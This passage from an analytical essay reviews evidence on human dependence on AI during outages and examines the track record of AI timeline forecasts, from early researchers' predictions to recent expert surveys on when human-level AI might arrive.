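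Wu's study covers January 2025 to October 2026, when AI was a much bigger part of programming. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 service failures across 30 providers and compared failures at OpenAI and Anthropic with activity on the Ethereum blockchain, where automated trading programs compete to profit from opportunities such as price differences between exchanges. The blockchain publicly records when a new program is released and what trades it then makes, so Wu could study people writing software separately from software that was already running.

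On the day of an eight-hour language model outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. Over the next three days it was 82, 66 and 123 per cent. If the usual level was the same each day, the four-day total was about 15 per cent below normal. Some of the missing releases were apparently only delayed. Trading programs already in operation kept exploiting price differences at their normal rate, because they have to act within milliseconds and can't wait several seconds for a language model to answer.

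The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu infers it from the drop in releases. The inference is reasonable, since problems at cloud-computing companies on the same days don't explain the drop. But the estimates are imprecise. The four-day loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 31 per cent, and the rebound on the last day could be chance. On a second blockchain, Base, the effect was smaller and appeared in only some measures.

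Liquidations, a type of trade in which programs repay risky loans in return for discounted collateral, also fell sharply during failures. Wu couldn't explain why, but these trades come in bursts when prices move, so the timing may have been a coincidence. People who write trading software for a blockchain are also an unusual group, probably much quicker to adopt new tools than most office workers.

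Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, simulated an outage to study a more ordinary range of work. Ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea went without chatbots for four working days and kept a diary. They put off some tasks, dropped some altogether and accepted lower standards in others. One who normally had ChatGPT correct emails to a professor decided that the English didn't need to be perfect. Another worked overtime or rearranged their schedule. Several avoided asking colleagues for help for fear of being a nuisance, though some who did ask found people more useful than the chatbot.

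All ten participants said AI had held back their skills. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. But the participants understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and felt the results were more their own.

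The study had ten participants, six of them students, so it can't show how common any of this is. Oh and colleagues chose participants partly for their dependence on chatbots and used no comparison group. The 200 diary entries are weak evidence of how often people missed the AI, because participants had to write at least five a day, which comes to exactly 200 for ten people over four days. The study is more useful for showing what people do when a chatbot disappears. Participants mostly waited for it to come back or lowered their standards.

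Some people won't give up AI even for an experiment. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble recruiting developers for a follow-up to its 2025 trial of how AI affects programmers' speed. It still found enough developers to publish estimates, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it reports that METR couldn't repeat the trial because developers refused to work without AI, even on a limited number of tasks. METR estimates that tasks took about 18 per cent less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. It warns that the benefit could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

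These developers may still be able to program without AI. But their refusal to do so makes dependence harder to study, because researchers need a comparison group that works without it.

Companies can also withdraw an AI permanently, or change it so much that its users feel they have lost it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) identifies 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions on 19 platforms. The companies were evidently able to go ahead, so people's dependence on an AI does not by itself prevent a shutdown. It is more likely to prevent one when those people also have the power to keep the system running.

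### How strong the dependence is

The previous section distinguished losing a skill, being unable to switch a machine off without great harm or expense, and being unable to overrule it. The evidence is strongest on skills, and it is stronger for people failing to learn them than for people forgetting them. Bastani and colleagues found a failure to learn in a randomised trial. The main evidence of forgetting is the Polish study, during which workload also changed. Even if experienced staff kept their skills, a hospital or a software company could eventually run short of skilled people if its trainees never learned the job.

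The outages show that switching AI off already disrupts work, though the measured effects have so far been modest: late software, dropped tasks and some overtime. None of these studies documents a failure that did great harm, and the blockchain programs kept most of their trading going because they didn't need a language model to run. Organisations that use AI to make decisions minute by minute would be more exposed, and a study of programmers who can put off their work until the next day tells us little about how those organisations would fare.

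The studies here provide the least evidence about the power to overrule AI. Some of Claude's users gave up their own judgement, but they did so in private conversations and could have stopped. No study tested whether an institution could still reject its AI's decisions. Researchers could test this by giving a hospital's staff cases in which the program is known to be wrong, counting how often they catch the mistake, and repeating the test every few years.

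The threshold premise is therefore wrong about the loss of skills, which can begin with a chatbot from 2023. No study here contradicts the narrower version, that society as a whole loses control only when AI is strong or nearly so, and a sceptic can still hold it.

Short studies would be unlikely to contradict this claim even if it were false, because most of the people they test learned their work before AI arrived. If careers last 30 years and people retire at a steady rate, a profession replaces less than 1 per cent of its members in three months but half of them in 15 years. The Polish doctors could still examine a patient unaided because they had been doing it for decades. Their successors' ability to do so will depend on how hospitals train them.

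Short interruptions also let people wait. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study admitted putting things off until it was over. People who know a system is gone for good can't do that, but they have reason to retrain, hire and simplify their work. A society is unable to go back only if years of such effort would fail, and no four-day study can test that. There is also no similar society without AI to compare it with.

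For the same reasons, a brief outage that does little damage doesn't prove that people could manage without AI permanently. Italy's developers coped well in April 2023, but they had written almost all their earlier code without ChatGPT. A developer who started work this year may never have written code without it.

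## How past forecasts of AI and other technologies turned out

The premise that strong AI is centuries away is a forecast, and people have been forecasting strong AI since the 1950s. Because strong AI has not arrived, the only forecasts proved wrong so far are those that predicted it too early. The many failed optimistic forecasts are therefore weaker evidence for the sceptics than they seem. A forecast made in 1960 that strong AI would take 300 years, for example, could not yet have been proved too pessimistic. To see whether experts also make that mistake, we have to look at things that once seemed very distant and now exist.

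### Early promises

The most quoted early forecast comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives the usual date for the quote, 1965. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960, which moves Simon's deadline from 1985 to 1980.

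In the same paper, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest advantage over machines, such as handling rough surroundings or serving others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the predictions in Simon's paper "hold up remarkably well". That judgment is fair, but Simon did write that machines would be technologically capable of any human work, and in 1980 they weren't close.

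He had been bolder in a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes him as saying that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

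The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher accused the reporter of making up quotations. But Minsky did write in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. John McCarthy, another pioneer, said in 1977 that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs", as sceptics argue, but he didn't conclude that the wait must be long. He thought it would take "five to 500 years".

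Some early researchers were less optimistic than the most vocal forecasters. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no forecast, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years.

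The early failures support the sceptic's case, because some of the field's most knowledgeable people badly underestimated the problem. That is a reason to add years to an optimistic forecast today, but not centuries, since a 20-year forecast fails whether the true answer is 80 years or 800.

### Distant prospects that arrived

The standard example of the opposite mistake is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy. On 11 September 1933 he opened a discussion at the British Association's meeting in Leicester, which Nature reported in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). The Otago Daily Times, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), printed a cable from London reporting that he called the hope of releasing energy by splitting atoms "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and, as the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*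 explains, speeding up the protons took substantially more energy than the splitting released.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought about Rutherford's remark as he walked through London that autumn. In his recollections, *England 1933* (1967), he says it suddenly occurred to him how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If each split atom sets off the next, nobody has to supply the energy for every collision, so Rutherford's calculation no longer applies. The first reactor ran in Chicago nine years later, in December 1942.

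The usual account is too harsh on Rutherford. He gave no date, and in a fuller version of his remark he spoke only of the means and knowledge available at the time, about which he was right. Szilard's idea didn't make atomic power imminent, because he still needed an element that would keep the reaction going, and physicists didn't discover until the end of 1938 that uranium atoms split. But anyone who took "moonshine" to mean that atomic power was generations away was proved wrong within a decade.

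In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the board game Go. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, said the methods that worked for chess would not be enough, because searching blindly through possible moves was useless in Go and a program would have to play intelligently, as a person does.

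According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. In March 2016, nineteen years after Hut's hundred-year forecast, it beat Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank, by four games to one. It beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017.

Hut was not a Go programmer, and he qualified his forecast with "may". Fotland was right that blind search would fail, since AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned to judge positions. Fotland and Rutherford both described the limits of existing methods accurately. But it is a mistake to infer a date from those limits, because knowing that every existing method fails doesn't tell us how soon someone will have the new idea that's needed.

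However, people retell the Rutherford story because it is ironic. Hardly anyone remembers the physicists who dismissed an idea that then went nowhere. Suppose experts called 100 technologies very distant and were right about 90 of them. A collection of famous mistakes would contain only the other ten, and its readers might conclude that such experts are always wrong.

The cases of Rutherford and Go therefore show only that someone can be eminent, well informed and right about the obstacles, and still forecast the date very badly. They can't show that forecasts of a distant date fail often, let alone usually, but they do count against being nearly certain of one.

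### A larger sample

To do better than anecdotes, researchers have to collect forecasts without picking out the embarrassing ones. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, searched the online literature and found 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012. Ninety-five of them gave a timeline for AI of roughly human ability. To compare these timelines, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reduced each one to a single median estimate in a 2012 paper.

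*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that estimates of when AI would arrive were scattered and showed no sign of converging over the decades. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing. This tendency was shared by experts, non-experts and people whose forecasts had already failed.

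Someone who has studied the field for decades ought to do better than that. But the figures for spread leave out dates beyond 2100, which are the forecasts closest to the premise that strong AI is centuries away. The figures show that forecasters disagreed widely, but not whether the few who expected a very long wait had better judgement.

Muehlhauser also warns against reading much into the collection. In a version with 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Someone with different contacts might have collected quite different forecasts.

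Another reason to distrust the dates doesn't depend on this sample. Armstrong and colleagues draw on research into expert judgement, which finds that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique problems without it. A weather forecaster can improve by checking each forecast against the next day's weather, but an AI researcher who predicts strong AI for 2060 gets no such practice, however much they know about AI.

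Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", meaning hard work on a problem people know how to solve, from "insight", which requires new and unexpected ideas. People can often predict grind quite well. The steady growth of computing power, for example, has come from many engineers making many improvements. Insight is much harder to predict. Nobody can reliably predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem.

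Ng and Walsh both think that strong AI requires insight. If they are right, it is the kind of advance whose timing people predict worst, and a forecast of "centuries" deserves no more trust than one of "20 years". A sceptic could better defend a confident long forecast by arguing that strong AI needs a known and enormous amount of grind, because people could then estimate how long the work would take.

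### Experts, an outsider and a futurist

Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and his colleagues also examined five famous predictions in detail. They tried to judge each by what a sensible reader could have known at the time.

McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the computer designer Nathaniel Rochester wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. They wanted ten people to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, because the four knew computers as well as anyone, divided the problem sensibly and recognised many of the difficulties. The forecast still turned out to be wildly wrong, but the four had promised only a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems and set no date for solving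 them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he compared it to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He said the field kept having early successes, making grand claims and then running into unexpected trouble. He predicted that the current optimism would fade too, because people use context to understand ambiguous language and recognise objects without conscious reasoning, and programs of the time could do neither.

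Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient". Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poorly argued, but after reading it he judged that Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers of the time would have done well to listen to Dreyfus.

They would have done less well to accept his conclusion. Dreyfus suggested that computers might be near their limits, and that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines with digital computers. Researchers later found new methods for many of the problems he had described. Dreyfus was the best early critic of AI, but he was much better at finding obstacles than at judging how long they would last. Muehlhauser reads him more kindly, and thinks that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with 1960s techniques. On that reading Dreyfus made a smaller mistake,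 but he also gave no reason to think that better techniques would take centuries.

Kurzweil was an optimist whose predictions were specific enough to check. Armstrong and colleagues divided the forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers couldn't classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive for forecasts made ten years ahead.

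Kurzweil's own assessments were far more favourable. One that he commissioned rated 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86 per cent. The two exercises counted the predictions differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify caution when forecasters assess their own predictions.

### A sceptic who keeps score

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also grades his own predictions, but he does it in public and leaves the originals in place. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled many of them "no earlier than" a given year, and others "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

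In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his 2018 forecasts held up pretty well but that he was "a little too optimistic", though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He predicted that before 2025 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, and he reports that none has done so yet. He also knows of no robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and says this was too optimistic.

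Brooks's best-known success concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas already published. Language models became that big thing in 2023, and the key paper behind them dated from 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the technology would be. A stricter judge might not count the prediction as correct, because language models are a form of deep learning.

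Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is also hard to judge. He said that no major US city would have a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Google's sister company Waymo appears to offer one already. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks used Waymo to explain a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but with hidden human help. His doubt is reasonable, because when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human checks at dead traffic lights that some blocked the junctions. But passengers who reach the right address with nobody at the wheel may still think his forecast was wrong.

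In the same update he settled seven forecasts early. Six were predictions that something would not happen before 2027 or 2028, and he counts them all as correct. The seventh, that tourists would be making regular suborbital flights by 2026, was wrong.

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If Brooks says "not before 2028" and the robot arrives in 2100, he is right. His successes are evidence that companies oversell their robots and that machines take longer to reach ordinary homes and streets than enthusiasts claim, but they don't show that he can tell a 20-year wait from a 200-year one. Most of the settled forecasts also concern physical machines and their deployment, so they provide little evidence about how quickly software will learn to reason or write.

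Brooks has been a less reliable guide there. In an essay on mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks (2017) observed that no AI program could understand a one-page program as well as a student could after a month of classes. He took this as a sign that AI was a long way from improving itself. Nine years later, programmers routinely have chatbots explain and repair much longer programs, whether or not that counts as understanding.

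In the same essay, Brooks endorses Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. His example is GPS, which came close to cancellation several times, though power grids and aircraft now rely on it. He thinks AI probably fits the pattern, but that its long-run effects will take longer to arrive than most people suppose.

Even so, Brooks's dated list does not put strong AI centuries away. The closest item is a robot that understands itself and other people the way a six-year-old understands people, which he expects "not in my lifetime". So someone who trusts Brooks above every other forecaster has a reason to doubt that strong AI will arrive before 2050, but has no dated forecast from him for the years after that.

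## What AI researchers say when asked for dates

Brooks's published list stops at 2050, but when the writer Martin Ford interviewed leading AI researchers for a book in 2018, Brooks gave 2200 as the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. So the distance premise has been at least one prominent researcher's best guess. A date alone gives critics little to examine, but Robin Hanson reached a similar figure by a method that anyone can check.

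### Hanson's estimate

Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993 and attended a conference on probability in AI in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over the previous twenty years the field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, at least in the areas he knew best, and that progress had not noticeably sped up. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

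He kept asking experts the same question until 2017, about fifteen in all. Melanie Mitchell said 5 per cent for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan said 10 per cent for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so that a program can reason with them. Claire Cardie said 20 per cent for natural language processing. Wendy Hall said less than 1 per cent for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human level twenty years earlier.

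A fractional-progress estimate turns such an answer into a date by dividing the years spent by the share of the distance covered. If a field covers 5 per cent in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years at that rate. If it covers 10 per cent, the whole distance takes 200. Subtracting the 20 years already spent leaves between 180 and 380 years, hence the figure of two to four centuries.

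One attraction of the method is that experts judge a past they have watched instead of predicting the future. Hanson also asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it around its successes. But small differences in the answers produce enormous differences in the dates. Cardie's 20 per cent, given in 2013, implies human-level language processing in 2093. Hall's answer from the same meeting implies that computer-assisted training will reach human level after 3990.

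AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared Hanson's answers with those from a larger survey it ran in 2016. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives the median wait implied by Hanson's experts as 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2392. An answer of 5 per cent in 2012 implies exactly that date, since covering 5 per cent of the distance in the 20 years from 1992 means taking 400 years to cover all of it. The 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the way to human level it had come in that time. Their 107 usable answers implied a median wait of 36 years.

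Experience explains part of the gap. Hanson asked only people who had spent at least twenty years in their field. In AI Impacts' own survey, researchers with that much experience gave a median wait of 142 years, though there were only eight of them. The median was 24 years among those with less than ten years' experience.

If progress has sped up, newcomers have seen mostly the fast years, and their answers describe the current pace better. Alternatively, newcomers may overrate whatever is happening when they arrive. AI Impacts leaves both possibilities open. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents thought progress in their subfield was accelerating, which favours the first explanation, but many of those answers came from the same newcomers. Of the nine Hanson experts whose views on acceleration AI Impacts could classify, four saw acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown.

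Even the veterans' 142 years is far short of 372. Hanson asked whichever experts he happened to meet, and they came from subfields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. The "centuries" in the best-known estimate therefore depend heavily on a small group of his acquaintances.

### What a straight line assumes

Critics raised a more basic objection about computing power in 2021. The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's first question. Assuming that progress continues at the same rate means assuming that whatever drove it continues too. A thousandfold increase every 20 years would multiply computing power by about 10^56 over 372 years. A more careful estimate, in which the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years and spending grows with the world economy, gives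 about 10^53.

The critics estimated that this would allow a single AI system to use vastly more computation in training than evolution needed to produce human brains, and more than conventional computers could perform with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth from the Sun. Since evolution did produce human intelligence, they concluded that the straight line must be wrong somewhere, and that perceived progress would speed up as computing power grew.

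An expert could judge past progress correctly and still get the date wrong. One dollar growing at 10 per cent a year becomes $100,000 after about 121 years, which is a tenth of the way to a million. If it kept gaining dollars at the same average rate, it would need over a thousand more years to reach the million, but at 10 per cent growth it needs only about 24. If ability in AI grows in a similar way, an expert can truthfully report that the field has come 5 per cent of the way in twenty years, and the goal can still be quite close.

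The objection assumes that a lack of computing power holds AI back. Someone who thinks, as Ng did, that the field lacks ideas can reply that no amount of computing would supply them. That is a fair reply, but it also weakens the case for the straight line, because ideas needn't arrive at a steady rate either.

Hanson himself seems to think of AI progress in terms of inputs. He has converted three centuries of it into about twenty doublings of the world economy, at fifteen years each, and written that the remaining progress would take months if the economy came to double monthly. On that view, AI needs a certain amount of growth, which will take centuries only if growth stays at its old pace. Investment in AI had already sped up by 2016, when a review by Muehlhauser quoted Russell's estimate that industry had probably put more money into AI in the previous five years than governments had since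 the field began.

Hanson's answers are also old enough to compare with what followed. The most impressive demonstration he saw in 2012 was a program that described simple videos in sentences, and human judges found 26.7 per cent of its descriptions true. Commercial chatbots now routinely describe videos. In Mitchell's field, a critic in the early 2020s gave a language model ten letter-string analogies of the kind she had studied and reported that it got nine right. Ten puzzles prove little about analogy in general, and the model may have seen similar ones in training. Still, Mitchell's 5 per cent in twenty years and Cardie's 20 per cent for language both look like poor guides to the decade that followed.

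Hanson's case has held up better in robotics. Aaron Dollar told him in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1 per cent of the way in twenty years, though progress was speeding up, and Brooks still knows of no robot that can carry a parcel into a house. But strong AI, as defined here, concerns intellectual tasks, so slow progress in robotics need not delay it.

Averaging over subfields can also make an estimate too late or too early. A subfield can stay at 10 per cent for ever without delaying human-level AI if a new method makes it unnecessary. Chatbots, for example, answer factual questions without the hand-built stores of facts that researchers in knowledge representation once worked on. But AI Impacts notes that some subfields important to human-level AI may not exist yet, and nobody can report progress on those.

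### Four surveys by AI Impacts

A simpler approach is to ask researchers for the date itself, as AI Impacts has done four times. Each time, it asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and when every occupation would be fully automatable.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, gives the fullest press account in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The dates below are when the combined answers reach a 50 per cent chance.

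| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2116 (median answer only) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The expected date also moved 19 years earlier. AI therefore did not stay a fixed distance away in these surveys, although the latest wait is close to the twenty years that AI forecasts have a reputation for always giving.

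The size of that change is also a reason for caution about all four figures. If researchers had firm grounds for 2059 in 2022, one year's events should hardly have moved their estimate by 12 years. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, before any more recent developments in AI, so 2042 can't be taken as what researchers think now.

Median forecasts leave out much of what matters for planning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast from the 2023 survey put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10 per cent. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the results and found that the chance reached 20 per cent in 2031 but did not reach 80 per cent until 2110. Researchers as a group thus gave about a one in five chance that HLMI would take more than 87 years or never arrive.

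An older survey has the same long tail. Muehlhauser describes a poll that asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2050, and the average was 2072. For a 90 per cent chance, the median was 2070 and the average was 2168. The average can be a century later than the median only if some people gave extremely late dates, so a small minority of these scientists evidently expected that it could take centuries. Muehlhauser observes that experts could have widely agreed that such machines were at least a century away, but did not.

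### Tasks and occupations

The last column of the table supports the sceptic much better. In 2023 the combined forecast put HLMI in 2047 and the automation of all occupations in 2116, 69 years later. In 2024 the gap was 56 years.

The difference is hard to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the difference either, because both questions concern what machines could do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected people to have such machines and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

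People may give later dates for "every occupation" because it makes them picture a surgeon or a judge and notice the obstacles, while "every task" is abstract. If so, the later dates might be the more considered ones. It is equally possible that people think of jobs they don't want machines to do, such as a priest's, and predict what society will accept rather than what machines will be able to do. We can't tell which happened unless a survey asks people to explain their answers.

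The gap between forecasts for full automation of labour and for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also existed before chatbots. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports median answers of 50 years for a 10 per cent chance of full automation of labour, 100 years for 50 per cent and 200 years for 90 per cent. When AI Impacts asked about HLMI in the same survey, the median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 40 years.

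Someone who wants survey evidence for the distance premise should therefore cite the occupations question. In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 results, the chance that all occupations are automatable reaches 50 per cent in 2110 and 80 per cent only in 2843. Each researcher gave three probabilities, each for a particular year, and Adamczewski fitted a curve to each researcher's three points before combining the curves. The 2843 date therefore depends on the shape of those curves far beyond the period most respondents had in mind. When he pooled the two questions, the 50 per cent date was 2073.

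But the occupations question does not support the stronger reading of "centuries away", that strong AI has practically no chance of arriving within a hundred years. The same calculation gives a 20 per cent chance that all occupations will be automatable by 2051. HLMI and full automation of labour also require more than strong AI does, since they include manual work and machines must be cheaper than people. A researcher who expects either one in 2100 could consistently expect strong AI well before that.

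### A panel with a narrower definition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction on many subjects. Its definition of AGI is closer to strong AI because it leaves out physical work. The system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

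The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

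People often quote 2050 without the condition that AGI arrives by 2100. Removing the condition means multiplying the probabilities by 0.8, the chance that it is met. A forecaster who held all the median views would then give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. They would put the 50 per cent point in the late 2050s and leave a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. The question is also about when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so a forecaster who expects long arguments over this would give a later date than for AGI itself.

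On average, the panel's experts put a 24 per cent chance on AI ranking by 2040 with a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and 11 per cent on something greater, comparable to the rise of humans. They therefore gave transformative AI a total chance of about 35 per cent, but gave AGI by 2039 only about 20 per cent. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but many of these experts evidently think that AI could transform society without meeting a strict definition of AGI. If they are right, even a correct estimate of when AGI arrives would be a poor guide to when society changes.

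### Needing a breakthrough and being centuries away

The distance premise is that strong AI is a long way off because it needs fundamental breakthroughs. Many researchers agree that the breakthroughs are needed. Fortune reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, a panel of 24 experienced researchers listed abilities that AI systems lacked in the accompanying report, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

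This is good support for half of the premise, but it doesn't show how long the breakthroughs will take. A more recent poll suggests that researchers don't think needing a breakthrough means AGI is far off. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of those surveyed, 52.4 per cent said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. But 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years, a total of 66 per cent.

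Those two groups add up to more than 100 per cent of the researchers, so they must overlap. At least 19 of the 103 researchers said both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will exist within five years. They may be wrong about the date, but they evidently see no contradiction in expecting a breakthrough soon.

A media poll of 103 people is weak evidence about the whole field. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a fairly easy definition to meet. Only 3.9 per cent said AGI could never be built, and 12.7 per cent thought superintelligence, a much harder goal, might take more than 25 years. Anyone who expects AGI to take centuries should be among the 12.7 per cent, unless they think superintelligence will never come or declined to guess.

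### Who answers, and how well they forecast

Researchers' views differ according to where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at companies that AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own development. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff, but only 39 per cent of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

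Staff at AI companies can see unreleased systems and use AI heavily in their own work. They also chose to work there, usually own part of the company and spend their days among people who agree with them. So their confidence probably reflects both better information and stronger bias. The same doubt applies to the people most worried about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. It adds that others hotly contest many premises of such forecasts, and that even within this small community most people expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

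AI Impacts selects survey respondents by where they have published, not by reputation. For its latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 people whose work had appeared in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, about 10 per cent, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. With so few replying, the respondents may be unusually interested in the subject. In the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias by age or place of work, but can't show that people with different opinions about AI were equally likely to reply.

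Survey results could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts has the opposite concern, that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. These researchers tend to expect faster progress, so including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier.

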